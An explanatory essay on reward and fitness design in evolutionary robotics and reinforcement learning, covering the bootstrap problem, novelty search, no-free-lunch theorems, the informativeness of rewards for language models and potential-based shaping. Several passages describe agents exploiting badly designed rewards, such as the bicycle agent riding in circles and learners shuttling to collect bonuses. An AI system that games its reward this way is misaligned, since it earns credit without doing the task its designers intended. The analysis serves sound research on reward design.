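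Suppose one random controller in a million would deliver an object by luck. A population of 100 then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing such a controller, and most experiments last only a few hundred generations. If one in a hundred would succeed instead, the first generation probably contains a successful controller, and selection can begin. How severe the problem is depends on what the learner can already do, which is also why success-only training can work for a language model that already gets some answers right.

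In *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, Floreano and Urzelai got very different results from three network designs judged by the same score. Their robot had to drive over a black patch to switch on a light, then go to a grey area under the light and stay there. The score was the share of 500 time steps that the robot spent on the grey area with the light on, so a robot that completed only half the sequence got nothing. Networks whose connections adapted during the trial reached about 0.6, and networks that inherited a fixed strength for each connection reached about 0.5. The third design, which gave all the connections into a neuron the same fixed strength, scored zero in every generation. Floreano and Urzelai attribute this to the design of the networks, but a designer who sees only zeros cannot tell whether a learner is incapable of the task or has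 yet to have its first success.

Partial credit avoids the bootstrap problem, but Nelson and colleagues argue that for truly complex behaviour, behavioural and incremental scores mainly optimise a strategy the designer already had. Floreano and Urzelai agree, and also argue that a detailed score can itself cause the bootstrap problem. Each new component needs a weight, and more components can create more local optima and make the task too hard for a random first generation.

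Nelson and colleagues' compromise is to begin with a tailored score and go over to success alone, combined with competition, once the robots can do the task at least badly. The maze game had a version of this built in. Whenever no controller in the population could win a game, the score became

F = d_max − c_1 · B_stuck − c_2 · B_motor

where d_max is the greatest distance the robot travelled, B_stuck is 1 if the whole team got stuck, B_motor is 1 if the robots demanded more of their motors than the motors could deliver, and c_1 and c_2 are constants. This fallback encourages robots to move about, on the reasonable belief that a robot has to cover ground to find a marker. As soon as any controller could win, the tournament score applied to everyone. After 450 generations, the best controllers could compete with ones that people had written for the game. Early hints of this kind don't count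 towards later scores, but they do decide which controllers survive to be scored, so they work much like a choice of starting state.

### Comparing scores on the same task

Few researchers have tested different classes of score against each other. In 2000 Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues compared four scores for a box-pushing robot. The simplest was the distance the box had moved by the end, minus half the remaining gap between robot and box. Another applied the same idea to the changes at each step. The other two used sensor readings, and one also rewarded fast, straight driving. All four produced reasonably competent controllers within 250 generations, and the simplest, which contained the least knowledge of the task, produced the best ones. Nelson and colleagues caution that the result was too weak statistically to generalise.

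Hamann and Divband Soorati (2015), in *The Effect of Fitness Function Design on Performance in Evolutionary Robotics*, compared four of the scale's seven classes of score by evolving simulated robots for tasks that included avoiding obstacles, driving to a goal and returning to a goal periodically. Their algorithm, NEAT, evolves the wiring of a neural network and the strengths of its connections. They examined how quickly evolution converged and how well the best controllers could adapt, and cross-compared the controllers using the different classes of score. They concluded that more prior knowledge can make a task easier, and that anyone comparing two studies should check which class of score each one used.

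The two results are compatible because prior knowledge can speed up the early stages and still lead to a worse final controller. Pushing a box seems to have been easy enough that learning could get started with every score. If so, the designers' extra assumptions could help little but could still do harm.

The survey offers indirect evidence, because Nelson and colleagues found that somebody had succeeded at each of the field's common tasks with an aggregate score or one containing little prior knowledge. They infer that many of the usual justifications for complicated scores are unsound, at least for simple tasks. But failed experiments mostly go unpublished, as they acknowledge, so a survey of successes can't show how often each class of score fails. The tasks were also modest, and the hardest required no more than three or four coordinated skills.

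### Changing the goal or helping the search

Knowledge built into a score can vary in its effect as well as its amount. A term in the score, like the robot arm's penalty for jerky motion, can be part of the goal or just a means to it. Doncieux and Mouret (2014), in *Beyond black-box optimization*, use this distinction to divide the field's methods into goal refiners and process helpers. In a lecture, Doncieux (2014) defines a goal refiner as something that aims to change which solution is best by adding requirements. A process helper is meant to make the search more efficient without changing the best solution. Both can be task-specific, meaning that they use knowledge of how to do the task, or task-agnostic. The four combinations might look like this for the robot and the lamp.

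| | Task-specific | Task-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Goal refiner | Slow down over the last metre | Work as well in a real room as in simulation |
| Process helper | Extra score for finishing near the lamp | Extra score for behaving unlike earlier robots |

These definitions depend on what the designer intends, which may differ from the actual effect. The reward for nearness at every step was meant as a helper, but it in effect refined the goal by making staying against the wall the best policy.

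Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, is an extreme case of task-agnostic help, since the score contains no measure of the goal at all. The algorithm summarises each robot's behaviour in a few numbers, such as the position in a maze where it finished, and keeps an archive of earlier behaviours. A controller's score is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours, among both the current population and the archive:

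novelty(x) = (1/k) · Σ distance(x, neighbour i)

In a maze with a dead end beside the goal, a score based on nearness to the goal keeps selecting robots that finish in the dead end. Under novelty search, the first robot to finish there scores well, but once dozens have done the same, another one scores almost nothing, and the search selects robots that finish somewhere new instead. Eventually one of them may finish at the goal, and the designer can stop the search. Trott and colleagues use a related idea in their paired attempts.

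The designer still has to choose how to summarize the robot's behavior. Finishing position suits a maze, because a robot that keeps reaching new places will probably come across the goal. If the summary were average wheel speed, a robot could keep producing new values while spinning in a corner. Position can also fail if the space is so large that the robot can always find new places far from the goal.

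Doncieux and Mouret found that researchers had recently proposed many task-agnostic helpers, and they see these as progress towards designing robot behaviour automatically. However, *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (2015) describes most studies in the field as relying heavily on the designer's expertise and personal intuition.

### Limits of the scale

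Nelson and colleagues present their scale as qualitative. It ranks the classes roughly, with some spanning several levels. Unlike a measure in bits, it cannot show how much more knowledge one score represents than another.

A score's place on the scale also depends on how the designer describes the task. Distance travelled is an aggregate score if the task is to move, but a hint that moving about is useful if the task is to find a lamp somewhere in the building. Scores can be hard to classify even when the task is clear. Nelson and colleagues class the light-switch score as tailored, although it gave no credit for intermediate steps.

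Floreano and Urzelai propose a different scheme, with three dimensions: whether a score judges the controller's inner workings or their effects, whether it needs outside instruments or only the robot's own sensors, and how many constraints it imposes. They call scores that judge effects "behavioural", which is close to the opposite of Nelson and colleagues' usage. They give two example scores for a walking robot. The first rewards a prescribed leg rhythm, plus distance covered with the belly off the floor. The second rewards running the motors and keeping the belly off the floor. The two schemes rank these scores in opposite orders. Floreano and Urzelai regard the first as more tightly controlled by the designer. On Nelson and colleagues' definitions, the first is tailored because it includes distance, while the second is purely behavioural and so ranks as containing more prior knowledge.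 Floreano and Urzelai also warn that robots evolved with the second score might dance about without getting anywhere, so a score with few constraints can still fail to capture the task's goal.

The scale is also limited because it covers only the formula. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that designers put knowledge into the choice of sensors and motors, the training environment and the initial conditions as well. In a second experiment from 1996, Floreano and Mondada gave their robot a simulated battery, which it could recharge at a spot marked by a light. Their formula was the earlier one without the factor for straight driving, so it scored only speed and distance from walls. Neither term concerns the battery, and most of what the designers built in about recharging was outside the formula. The robots still evolved to return and recharge, because a robot that ran out of power away from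 the charger would score less over a long trial. The researchers had also put the charger next to a wall, so that a robot that stayed there would score badly.

Even a score that contains a lot of task knowledge can leave room for surprises. Harvey and colleagues prescribed three stages for their triangle-seeking robot, but not how it should tell a triangle from a rectangle. According to Floreano and Urzelai, the evolved robot compared the activity of two light receptors at well-chosen points in its field of view, without elaborate image processing.

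## How informative objectives speed up learning

A learner cannot generalise without assumptions, so a designer who worries about passing on mistaken beliefs must still build some in. In the 1990s David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that if every possible problem is equally likely, every method of learning or searching does equally well on average. A method can beat chance only if it suits the problems it will meet.

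### Why a learner has to assume something

A simple example is a lock with two switches, each down (0) or up (1), that opens with only one of the four possible codes. Robot A tries the codes in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, and robot B tries them in reverse.

| Code that opens the lock | Tries for robot A | Tries for robot B |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 4 |
| 01 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 |

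Any other order also averages 2.5, as long as the robot never repeats a code. Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the result also covers methods that adapt to the scores observed so far, and that it holds for any performance measure based on those scores.

Now suppose the owner chooses 11 half the time and each of the other codes one time in six. Robot A then needs 1/6 · 1 + 1/6 · 2 + 1/6 · 3 + 1/2 · 4 = 3 tries on average, and robot B needs 2. The calculation combines two lists, one describing the method (how many tries it needs for each code) and one describing the world (how likely each code is), by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Wolpert shows that the performance of any search method takes this form, so it depends on how well the two lists match.

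A common reply to the theorems is that real problems are not all equally likely. Wolpert agrees, but points out that knowing this isn't enough to choose a method. If the owner's favourite code is 00, robot A is better.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that all methods perform equally well on average over a finite set of equally likely problems if, and only if, the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the scores among the options always produces another problem in the set. The two-switch lock meets this condition, but it no longer does if the lock also displays how many switches are right. The four codes then score 2, 1, 1 and 0. Those scores can be arranged in 12 ways, but only four are possible locks, because the code scoring 0 must be the exact opposite of the code scoring 2. A robot that knows this can open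 the lock in 2 tries on average. Igel and Toussaint report that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation.

Real problems may have simplicity in common. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Most possible data have no short program, since at most one string of bits in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. Real datasets, however, can be compressed a great deal. Neural networks also seem to favour simple patterns, even outside the field they were designed for. The team turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, into images and gave them to networks designed for vision. They then derived guarantees of accuracy on new cases that accounted for most of the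 networks' performance. Language models with random, untrained weights also preferred simple number sequences.

Wolpert had objected that an earlier argument from simplicity merely assumes a particular prior and then finds that some methods suit it. Goldblum and colleagues' experiments are a partial answer, since they show that the assumption fits a varied collection of real datasets. A general preference for simplicity can therefore replace a good deal of task-specific knowledge, but it doesn't help when the solution is random, such as a lock code chosen by coin tosses.

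### A neutral prior depends on a choice of machine

Even simplicity, which looks like the most neutral assumption a designer could make, depends on a choice of language, because it is measured by the length of a program. Theorists measure that length on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many such machines. For pure prediction, the choice of machine matters little because it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a bad choice can ruin the performance of an agent that acts.

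Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a program could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected return. Leike and Hutter take an arbitrary policy and construct a machine for running these programs that makes AIXI follow the policy. With this machine, most of the weight goes to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They call this weighting a dogmatic prior.

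Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent gives the threatening world a weight of 0.99. Departing from the policy then has an expected value of at most 0.01, so the agent follows the policy as long as doing so has a higher expected value. The agent never corrects its belief, because the threatening world looks exactly like an ordinary one until the agent departs from the policy. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep it following a policy that gets one bit in three right, although random guessing would get half right.

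Another of their machines makes an agent with a fixed lifetime indifferent between actions. It gives the agent a prior that in effect scrambles its actions with a random string before they reach the world. Faced with the lock, this agent would expect the same result from every setting of the switches.

Leike and Hutter call both machines unnatural, and a designer is unlikely to pick one by accident. But they have no definition of a natural machine. One could require that programs translate to and from some standard machine with few extra bits, but the designer would still have to choose the standard. Requiring short translations in only one direction would not rule out dogmatic machines, because the one in the example above needs only seven extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary machine. Forcing the agent to explore does remove the prior's influence in the long run, but the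 agent must then sometimes take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

### A lock with twenty switches

A bigger lock shows most clearly how much an objective can speed up learning. It has 20 switches, and the owner set the code by tossing a coin for each. The robot sets all the switches, pulls the handle and gets a reward only if the lock opens. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 codes, so random guessing takes that many attempts on average. A robot that never repeats a code needs about half as many, and by Wolpert's theorem no order of trying the codes does better on average.

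A designer who knows the code can instead tell the robot which switches are wrong after each attempt. The robot then changes those switches and opens the lock on its second attempt. If she tells it only how many switches are right, the robot can change one switch at a time, see whether the number rises or falls, and open the lock within 21 attempts.

Information theory can express the difference in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, then finding out whether it succeeded provides on average

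h(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.08 when p is 0.01, and about 0.00002 for the lock. A success would reveal all 20 bits of the code at once, but it almost never happens, and each failure eliminates one code in a million.

| What the robot finds out | Average information from the first attempt | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the lock opened | 0.00002 bits | 1,048,576 on average, guessing at random |
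| How many switches are right | 3.2 bits | At most 21 |
| Which switches are right | 20 bits | At most 2 |

The top row quantifies the bootstrap problem. In the other two rows, the extra information comes from the designer, who had to know the code to supply it, so the information includes any mistakes she makes about the code. If she is wrong about the seventh switch, a robot that follows only the marks will set that switch wrongly, earn a full set of "right" marks and never open the lock.

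A robot that treats the marks as evidence, and still checks whether the lock opens, loses much less. When its second attempt fails, it can test for a single error by reversing one switch at a time, which takes at most 20 more attempts. Twenty marks with one error in an unknown place still carry about 15.7 bits of information (20 − log₂ 20). But the robot can use that information only because it can check independently whether the lock has opened.

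### How much faster, in theory and in tests

Each correct mark rules out half of the remaining codes. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, prove that hints can speed up learning in much the same way when an agent has to explore many states. Their hint is an estimate, for every state s, of the return that the best policy would earn from there. The estimate Ṽ(s) can be wrong, but the true value V*(s) must never exceed it by more than a known factor β:

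V*(s) ≤ β · Ṽ(s)

The learner assumes that actions it has rarely tried could lead to high returns, and the hint limits how high. If the hint implies that an action can lead to a return of at most 2, and the learner could get 3 another way, that action cannot be the best one. The learner drops it after a few tries, along with every state it could reach only through that action. For example, if the learner starts in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at the left end, a good hint lets it rule out the right half.

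The theorem bounds the learner's regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy. The bound's main term grows with the square root of the number of attempts and the square root of the number of states that the hint cannot rule out. The usual bound uses the total number of states instead. By the theorem's bound, a learner that can ignore half the states needs about half as many attempts to reduce its average loss to a given level.

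Gupta and colleagues tested this in three small mazes, using hints made by multiplying the true values by random factors. Hints helped most in the corridor with a useless half, and much less in a corridor that ran only one way, where there was nothing to rule out. Moderate errors in the hints made little difference, but very inaccurate hints slowed learning badly in the corridors, where few paths lead to the goal. They did less harm in an open grid. Because the hints started from the correct answers, the tests show how the speed-up depends on a hint's accuracy, but not how accurate a designer's hints are likely to be.

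Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, find a much smaller effect. They measure a task's difficulty by how much reward an agent must give up to get from one state to another by the best route, using the pair of states for which this loss is largest. The known guarantees for one family of exploring algorithms get worse in proportion to this loss.

Dai and Walter give an example with two states, which can be pictured as rooms. An attempt to change rooms succeeds one time in 20. At each step, the agent's reward falls short of the highest possible reward by 0.11 in room one and 0.10 in room two. The agent therefore loses an average of 2.2 in reward going from room one to room two, and 2.0 going back. A hint that adds reward for entering room two and subtracts the same amount for leaving it can make the loss 2.1 in each direction. It cannot bring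 both losses below 2.1, because the added and subtracted rewards cancel over a round trip. Dai and Walter prove that in a large class of problems, hints of this form, which leave the best policy unchanged, reduce or increase the difficulty by at most a factor of two.

The two results are compatible because the learners use the hints differently. The hint given to Gupta and colleagues' learner is a reliable limit, which the learner uses to rule out states. Dai and Walter's learner only receives altered rewards and explores systematically regardless of them, so it has less to gain from the hints than a cruder learner.

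In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) worked mainly with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each state and updates the estimate after every step. They first generated about ten million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava. Only about 5,000 made the intended policy the best, and learning speed varied widely even among those.

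Two properties of a reward function help explain the variation. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the next best, and a large gap makes the best action easier to identify. The "subjective discount" is the lowest discount factor at which the intended policy is still the best. When it is low, the agent doesn't have to look far ahead to see why the policy is good. Sowerby and colleagues wrote a program that searches for rewards with a large action gap and a low subjective discount, and tested the rewards it found on a chain of 60 states with the goal at the far end and a discount factor of 0.95. They draw three principles from their experiments.

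- Penalise every step. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the goal is worth only about 0.05 from the start of the chain, and wasting a step lowers that by 0.0024. With a penalty of 1 per step, wasting a step costs 0.0485, twenty times as much. The penalty also makes the agent explore, because actions it has tried now look worse than actions it hasn't.
- Make the rewards for subgoals rise towards the goal. The team put a subgoal at every third state. Giving all of them the same small advantage over other states made learning slower than having no subgoals at all. Rewards that rose along the chain made it much faster.
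- Use a dense reward only with care. The program's best design gave every state its own reward and had a subjective discount of only 0.21. Another dense reward, with an action gap close to zero, did much worse.

The findings on subgoals and dense rewards suggest that some feedback along the way is not always better than none, contrary to a common intuition. However, the experiments are small, and the program can design a reward only if it is given the right action for every state.

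How informative a reward is also depends on what the learner can already do. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, measure a reward by how much it would improve the learner's current policy at the next update, as judged by an expert's policy. In its simplest form, their measure compares each action with the learner's average choice. It multiplies how much higher the expert rates the action by how much higher its reward is, then averages these products, giving more weight to states that both the expert and the learner visit and to actions the learner often takes.

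If the robot sets one switch of the lock correctly with probability q, and the mark is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the measure is proportional to q²(1 − q)². It is about 640 times as large for a switch the robot gets right half the time as for one it gets right 99% of the time. It is equally small for a switch the robot gets right only 1% of the time, because the robot so rarely makes the choice that would earn the reward. The formula for h(p) has the same shape, with its peak at one half.

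Devidze and colleagues used the measure to redesign the reward repeatedly during training. They prove that in a simplified setting the learner reaches the expert's behaviour in a number of rounds proportional to the number of actions, regardless of the number of states. They then tested the method on navigating four rooms and on fetching a key before going to a goal. Learning was faster with changing rewards than with fixed ones, especially for a group of learners that began with different bad habits. The researchers warn that repeatedly changing the rewards could also make learning unstable.

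An earlier experiment in Devidze's thesis shows the risk of designing rewards without such a method. In the four-room task, a hand-made reward gave 1 for the right action and −1 for any other in five important states, and the agent settled on behaviour that was worse than the best policy under the original reward. A program that chose rewards for the same five states, while requiring the best policy to remain the best, avoided the problem. The most informative reward by the thesis's measure gives the right action in every state the highest immediate reward, so the agent has almost nothing left to learn. But computing that reward requires the value of every state under the best policy, which the designer would know only after solving the task.

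### One bit per attempt in language models

The lock suggests that rewarding only success should work very badly for language models. Many developers first train a base model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, then use reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, rewarding only final success. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares how much a model could learn from each kind of training.

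Text prediction can provide as much as 16 bits of information per token at the start of training, when the model has to pick from tens of thousands of tokens, and provides about 3 bits per token for most of training. A success-or-failure reward provides at most 1 bit for a whole attempt, and attempts can be long. The first version of DeepSeek's R1 model used about 12,000 tokens for each problem from a mathematics competition, and a later version used 23,000. The essay estimates that the longest software tasks models could do at the time took over a million. A model trained on such a reward therefore gets less than one bit for every 10,000 to 1,000,000 tokens it produces. At a million tokens per attempt, that is around a millionth of what text prediction provides for the same amount of computation.

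Yet reinforcement learning can take a language model from rarely succeeding at a task to nearly always succeeding, sometimes within a few hundred updates. According to the essay, this is because reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in depth, while text prediction teaches a little about almost everything. The essay predicts that as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, models will improve less in areas that nobody trained them on. It acknowledges that its figures are only upper limits, that rewards for partial success could carry more information, and that much of the text on the internet is hardly worth learning from.

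Most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to any particular task. A reward for success provides only one bit, but that bit is entirely about whether the attempt worked. If only the number of bits mattered, a model should learn faster by imitating its own successful attempts token by token, since this provides far more bits than the reward does. In practice, this tends to work less well than reinforcement learning.

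Both accounts depend on what the base model already knows. The essay assumes that text prediction has supplied breadth and that reinforcement learning adds depth in chosen areas. The argument from relevance assumes that the base model already succeeds some of the time, so a small, well-aimed change is enough to make it reliable. Both accounts imply that a model could not learn a language from one-bit rewards alone, and that the gains should be narrow. They differ mostly on how much the shortage of bits will matter as tasks get longer.

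Prior knowledge can make the same reward much more informative. Suppose a robot has read about locks and their owners, and as a result sets each of the lock's switches correctly nine times in ten. It then opens the lock on 0.9^20, or about 12%, of its attempts, and each attempt provides about 0.53 bits, some 26,000 times as much information as before. A developer can get a similar effect by choosing tasks that the model solves about half the time. This is partly why DeepSeek could train another model, R1-Zero, on results alone.

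Knowledge in the base model can also be wrong, just as the designer's marks can. Suppose the robot's reading has misled it about the seventh switch, so that it sets that switch correctly only once in a thousand attempts but is as good as before on the other 19. It now opens the lock about once in 7,400 attempts, and the information per attempt falls to about 0.002 bits. The reward is accurate, so it will correct the mistake if training goes on long enough. But if the robot never tries the seventh switch the other way, no number of attempts will help, and it is in the same position as Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agent.

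## Adding hints without changing the goal

A hint can speed up learning, but the agent may earn more reward from the hint than from doing the task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem when training an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen (2016), in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account of the first experiments, in which they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. On each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

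The same thing can happen in a corridor with two squares, 1 and 2, and a goal beyond them. The robot starts on square 1. Entering the goal earns 1 and ends the run, and γ is 0.9. Walking straight to the goal has a return of 0.9, and shuttling between the two squares forever has a return of 0. If the designer adds 0.5 for every forward step, the return for walking straight to the goal rises to 0.5 + 0.9 · (1 + 0.5) = 1.85. But shuttling now earns 0.5 on every other step, for a return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 2.63, so a perfect learner would shuttle forever.

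### Hints that cancel out

The remedy is to take back, when the agent retreats, what it earned by advancing. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s) (phi), its potential, which expresses how promising she thinks the state is. The hint for a step from s to s' is then

F(s, s') = γ · Φ(s') − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding this hint to a reward function does not change the best policy, whatever potentials the designer chooses. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

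The proof consists of adding up the hints over a run, with the usual discounting. The first three steps contribute:

- γ · Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)
- γ² · Φ(s_2) − γ · Φ(s_1)
- γ³ · Φ(s_3) − γ² · Φ(s_2)

The first term on each line cancels the last term on the next line. After T steps only two terms remain:

total of the hints = γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If the run never ends, γ^T shrinks towards zero and the first term vanishes, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the run ends, the designer makes it vanish by giving the final state a potential of zero. Either way, the hints add up to −Φ(s_0), which depends only on where the run started. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to physics, where the energy needed to move between two points in certain force fields, such as gravity, is the same by every route.

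In the corridor, let Φ be 0.5 on square 1, 1 on square 2 and 0 at the goal. Moving from 1 to 2 now earns 0.9 · 1 − 0.5 = 0.4, and moving back earns 0.9 · 0.5 − 1 = −0.55. The step into the goal earns 1 from the task and −1 from the hint.

| Hint | Shuttle for ever | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 for each forward step | 2.63 | 1.85 |
| Potentials of 0.5, 1 and 0 | −0.5 | 0.4 |

The potentials lower both returns by 0.5, the potential of the starting square, so finishing is still better by 0.9. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. This holds even when the potentials are wrong, which is one attraction of getting them from a model that interprets images, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) proposes.

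The same form fixes the reward for nearness that kept a robot against a wall when γ was 0.9. The robot was two squares from the lamp in a straight line, but twelve steps away by the route round the wall. If the potential is minus the straight-line distance and the reward of 1 for arriving is kept, the discounted hints add up to 2 whether the robot stays or walks round. Walking round also earns the arrival reward, worth 0.9^11 or about 0.31 from the start, so its total is about 2.31, compared with 2 for staying.

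### Why other forms are not always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward can change the best policy, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

Hints that aren't based on potentials can add up to different totals for two routes of equal length between the same two places. Suppose a robot can pass a table on the left or on the right, and the hints add up to 0.1 more on the left. In a room where the right-hand route is better by 0.05, the hints give the left-hand route the higher total, so a robot that maximizes its total will take the worse route. The same hints do no harm in a room where the right-hand route is better by 0.2, or where something blocks the left. A designer who knows the room can therefore use many kinds of hint safely, but only potentials are reliable without that knowledge.

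The 1999 converse applies when the designer must allow for every possible move between states, including jumps across the room. Designers usually know that some of these moves can't happen. Jenner and colleagues proved that potentials remain the only safe additive form even when the designer can rule out many moves, as long as the remaining moves meet certain conditions.

Paying a bonus only once stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that it can still change which route the agent prefers. Suppose the lamp is three steps away by one door and six by another, and γ is 0.9. The short route has a return of 0.81 and the long one 0.59. A single bonus of 0.5 on the third step of the long route adds about 0.41, which makes the long route better.

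### A hint as a starting estimate

Q-learning keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the old estimate part of the way towards the sum of the reward it has just received and the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based hints have the same effect on Q-learning as different starting Q-values.

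One learner in the corridor starts with all its estimates at zero and receives the hints. A second learner receives no hints but starts with estimates of 0.5 for every action on square 1 and 1 for every action on square 2. Both then step from square 1 to square 2.

| Learner | Reward and hint | Discounted estimate for square 2 | Old estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With hints | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
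| With starting estimates | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The errors are equal, so both learners change their estimates by the same amount. Wiewiora shows by induction that this holds after every step if both have the same experiences. The second learner's estimates are always higher by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. If the learners choose actions by comparing estimates, they will therefore have the same probability of choosing any given action. Nearly all the usual rules compare estimates, including taking the action with the highest estimate and occasionally trying another at random.

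A potential is therefore a prior, which experience can correct. The designer's potential of 0.5 for square 1 was too low, because the return from there is 0.9. A learner that keeps trying all its actions will raise its estimate to 0.9, and would have lowered it to 0.9 if she had chosen 5. But the bonus of 0.5 for each forward step is part of what the learner is trying to maximise, so more experience only makes the learner better at shuttling.

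This result also fits Sutton and Barto's advice to put such knowledge in the initial value function. A designer who uses potentials writes the knowledge into the reward formula, but for a learner of this kind it acts as an initial value function.

Wiewiora concluded that when a program can list its states in a table, the designer should set the starting estimates and leave the reward alone. This is harder with a neural network, whose estimates for different states all change together, so hints are still useful there. Hints and starting estimates also stop being equivalent if the designer changes the potentials during training. The best policy stays the same if the hints account for the change properly, but Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, says it is unresolved how the speed of such changes relates to the stability of learning.

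### Where a run ends

The potential of the final state has to be zero, which is easy to get wrong because designers naturally give the goal the highest potential. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of zero, the shaped reward is γ · 1,000 for the first exit and 100 + γ · 10 for the second, so it favors the exit with no reward of its own whenever γ is above about 0.1.

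Setting both final potentials to zero restores the right order. But when the other potentials are negative, as they are when they represent minus the distance, any step that ends the run earns a positive hint, even if it ends in disaster. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, calculate these hints for a grid in which the agent has to cross a line of lava through a single gap. They scale the potentials so that the start has a potential of −1. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava earns a hint of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12.

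Dying in the lava and reaching the goal earn the same total from the hints over the whole run, so the lava is never the best choice. But early in training, an agent may die many times before it learns this.

### Learning within a limited time

The robot against the wall has a similar difficulty. With the potential-based hint, staying still earns 0.2 at every step, while the first step of the detour earns −0.7. If the robot takes the detour, its total reward from the hints stays below what it would have earned by standing still until the tenth step, when it is again two squares from the lamp. A learner that judges by short stretches of experience will at first prefer to stay.

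Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how much the choice of potential matters. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest path through the gap. The agent had no memory and saw only a patch of a nine-by-nine grid, either seven or five squares across. They trained it ten times under each condition, for three million steps each time. The results for the lava task follow.

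| Hint | Average success during training (7-square view / 5-square view) | Early attempts that ended in lava (7-square view / 5-square view) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% / 44% | 22.5% / 18.7% |
| Straight-line potential | 45% / 45% | 53.3% / 58.2% |
| Shortest-path potential | 84% / 79% | 28.9% / 43.0% |

They also tried an ordinary bonus that rewarded straight-line progress but gave no penalty for retreat, much like the first bicycle reward. None of the 20 agents trained with it learned either the lava task or a similar one with a wall. These agents had the same distance information as those trained with the straight-line potential, many of which did learn, so the form of the hint made the difference.

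The straight-line potential assumes that the way is clear, and in these tasks it wasn't. The safe form kept this hint from changing the goal, but the hint didn't speed up learning on the lava task and led to more than twice as many early deaths. On the wall task with the smaller view, it lowered average success from 94% to 82%. The shortest-path potential worked much better with lava, but the designers had to compute it from a full map that the agent never saw.

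Even accurate hints sometimes failed. On the wall task with the smaller view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while all ten agents without hints learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the small reward for standing still was the cause. They shifted the potentials to penalize standing still instead, but two of ten agents still never learned, and the researchers do not know why.

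### Why adding a constant matters

If each state's potential is its true value, the best action gets a reward of exactly zero and every other action gets less, so an agent only has to find the action that gets zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that learning can stall even with these perfect potentials.

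Whether it can do so quickly depends on its starting estimates. After the agent tries an action for the first time, its estimate for that action rises only if

reward + hint > (1 − γ) · starting estimate

If the estimates start at 1, even the best action fails this test, so the agent has to try every action, perhaps many times. If they start at −1, poor actions may pass, and the agent may settle on whichever it tried first. In a 25-by-25 grid, starting at zero quickly led to a good policy, while starting at 1 or −1 did not lead to one within 100,000 steps.

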